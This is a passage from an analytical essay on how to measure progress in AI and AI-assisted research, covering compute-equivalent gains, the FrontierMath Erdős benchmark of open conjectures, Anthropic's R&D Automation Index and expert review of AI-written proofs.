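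They also attribute the gains mainly to many small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute 88% of the gain they can account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more training data. This conclusion is less secure than their measurements because the models they trained had at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in estimating how fast LSTMs improve with scale would become a large one when extrapolated to the far bigger models of 2023.

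If most of the gains from better algorithms need scale, AI progress could slow sharply once computing budgets stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model in which better algorithms help only until their quality A reaches the amount of training compute T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 20 does nothing. But the paper suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected budgets to keep growing. If budgets stopped growing, they might look for and find different methods, though we can't judge from past gains how likely that is.

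Compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute a new method saves in reaching the same result as a named older method. Like research productivity, it measures progress from a baseline, so it doesn't need to refer to a best possible algorithm. Two estimates are comparable only if they use the same older method at the same scale.

### Counting solved problems

Mathematicians can count results directly, because a problem is either solved or open. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and AI developers have used them informally to show what their systems can do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) points out that developers announce successes but not failures, so outsiders don't know how many problems the systems tried or what the attempts cost.

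Even the number of successes can depend on what we count. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a system that tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. Because some problems have several parts or variants, the nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously solved.

To make a fairer test, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He chose only conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. AI systems must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Each system gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

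In the first run, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models settled none. Astra also disproved a third, but that attempt didn't count because its $405 cost was over the budget. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled five in all. The first run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per success, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, so the three extra solutions cost an average of more than $65,000 each. This resembles the decline in research productivity, since the cheapest solutions came first and later ones took more effort.

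By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The count of 17 describes the state of the field. It can't fall, and it can rise because more people tried, because they spent more or because their methods improved. Astra's score of two holds effort constant, since it measures what one system can do on a fixed budget.

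The highest possible score is unknown because some of the conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case no system could reach 68. Systems can still be compared, since one that settles five conjectures has settled more than one that settles two. But the list can run out. Solutions will also enter the training data of later models, and comparing those models fairly will mean dropping the solved problems, which shortens the list each time.

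### How much each problem should count

The 68 conjectures count equally but aren't equally informative. Three concern the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. This number is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each conjecture proposes one of these values. A system that proved it was 6 could settle all three and score 4.4%, more than Astra's original 3%. Seven others concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. One insight might settle several of these too, though Adamczewski and Bloom would find that surprising.

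Weighting problems unequally brings back the difficulty in Laudan's account that close comparisons depend on the weights. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a separate collection of open problems is sorted into several tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions. These tiers rank the problems but don't determine how many minor problems a major one is worth.

Measuring progress requires some judgement of importance, because solving trivial problems isn't much of an achievement. Choi recounts that from 1975 to 1988 the American senator William Proxmire gave monthly "Golden Fleece" awards to publicly funded projects, many of them scientific, that he considered a waste of money. Choi thinks Proxmire was right that some aims in science have little value, whether or not he picked the right ones. Thomas Bloom's list is more credible than Proxmire's because Bloom knows the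 problems well, and because he chose them before anyone knew which ones AI would solve, so he couldn't select them to make the systems look good or bad.

Another possibility is to weight solutions by their influence. Quanta Magazine reports that after one AI solution, mathematicians used related techniques within days to solve other important problems. Influence is better evidence of importance than a guess made in advance, since a famous problem may have an easy solution from which mathematicians learn little. But influence can take decades to appear, so it is of little use for comparing this year's systems with last year's.

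Counting solutions also leaves out work that mathematicians value. The test gives no credit for proving that a conjecture implies a more famous one, though experts would often regard such a proof as the last word on the original conjecture. A system also has to translate its argument into Lean, which can be a huge task. OpenAI's natural-language proof for a different Erdős problem took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

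Most importantly, the test measures solving problems and not finding them, so a mathematician who poses ten good new questions gets no credit for them. Adamczewski and Bloom note that mathematicians admired Erdős for his questions as much as for his theorems. The test presupposes the problem-solving account of progress, and Thomas Bloom decides which problems count.

### The share of research that AI does

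One can also measure how much of the research AI systems do. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index does this for the company's own AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and found that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It found no work at AL5.

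The index measures the share of activity led by AI, which can rise without any increase in useful results. Suppose a company does 100 tasks a month and AI leads one of them. If the company adds 34 pointless tasks, all led by AI, and tasks count equally, the share rises from 1% to 26% although nothing else has changed. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls Anthropic's result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The increase at Anthropic probably reflects better systems, since a company has little reason to pay for pointless work, but the index alone can't show how much faster its research is going.

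The ratings also come from Anthropic's own models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If a newer model rates the work more generously than its predecessor, the index can rise even if nothing else has changed. Having the same model rate the records from both months would remove that error, and having people rate a sample would show whether the model is too generous in general.

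Unlike growth rates and compute-equivalent gains, the index has a final level, at which AI does all the work without human involvement, so it measures progress-to. Reaching that level would mean that Anthropic had automated its research, but it would not show whether the research was going well.

Research productivity can be adapted to include AI, because Bloom and colleagues already convert spending on equipment into effective researchers. Suppose a laboratory spends $8 million on salaries and $2 million on computing, and the relevant wage is $100,000. It then has 100 effective researchers. If AI lets it halve its spending on salaries by spending $1 million more on computing, it has 70. Its research productivity rises by 43% if its technology keeps improving at the same rate, but falls if the improvement slows by more than 30%. This calculation accounts for both costs and results, but requires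 an agreed measure of the laboratory's output.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues looked at results instead, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering in both projects, so the projects were highly automated by a measure of activity. But the original authors rejected the results, judging that neither project had produced anything the field should accept. Relying on their verdict is close to Kuhn's standard, since it leaves the decision to people who work on the problem.

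Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and researchers who have already answered a question may favour their own approach. Blind review reduces that bias. In the second round of the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, thirty experts reviewed 39 proofs by four AI systems without knowing which system had written which. Seven of the ten problems had at least one proof that received a passing grade. First Proof gave the systems precise statements that its contributors had already proved, while the agents in the case studies also had to decide what would count as a good answer, so the two findings don't conflict. Blind review also takes a lot of experts' time, because they have to repeat the reading for each new system.
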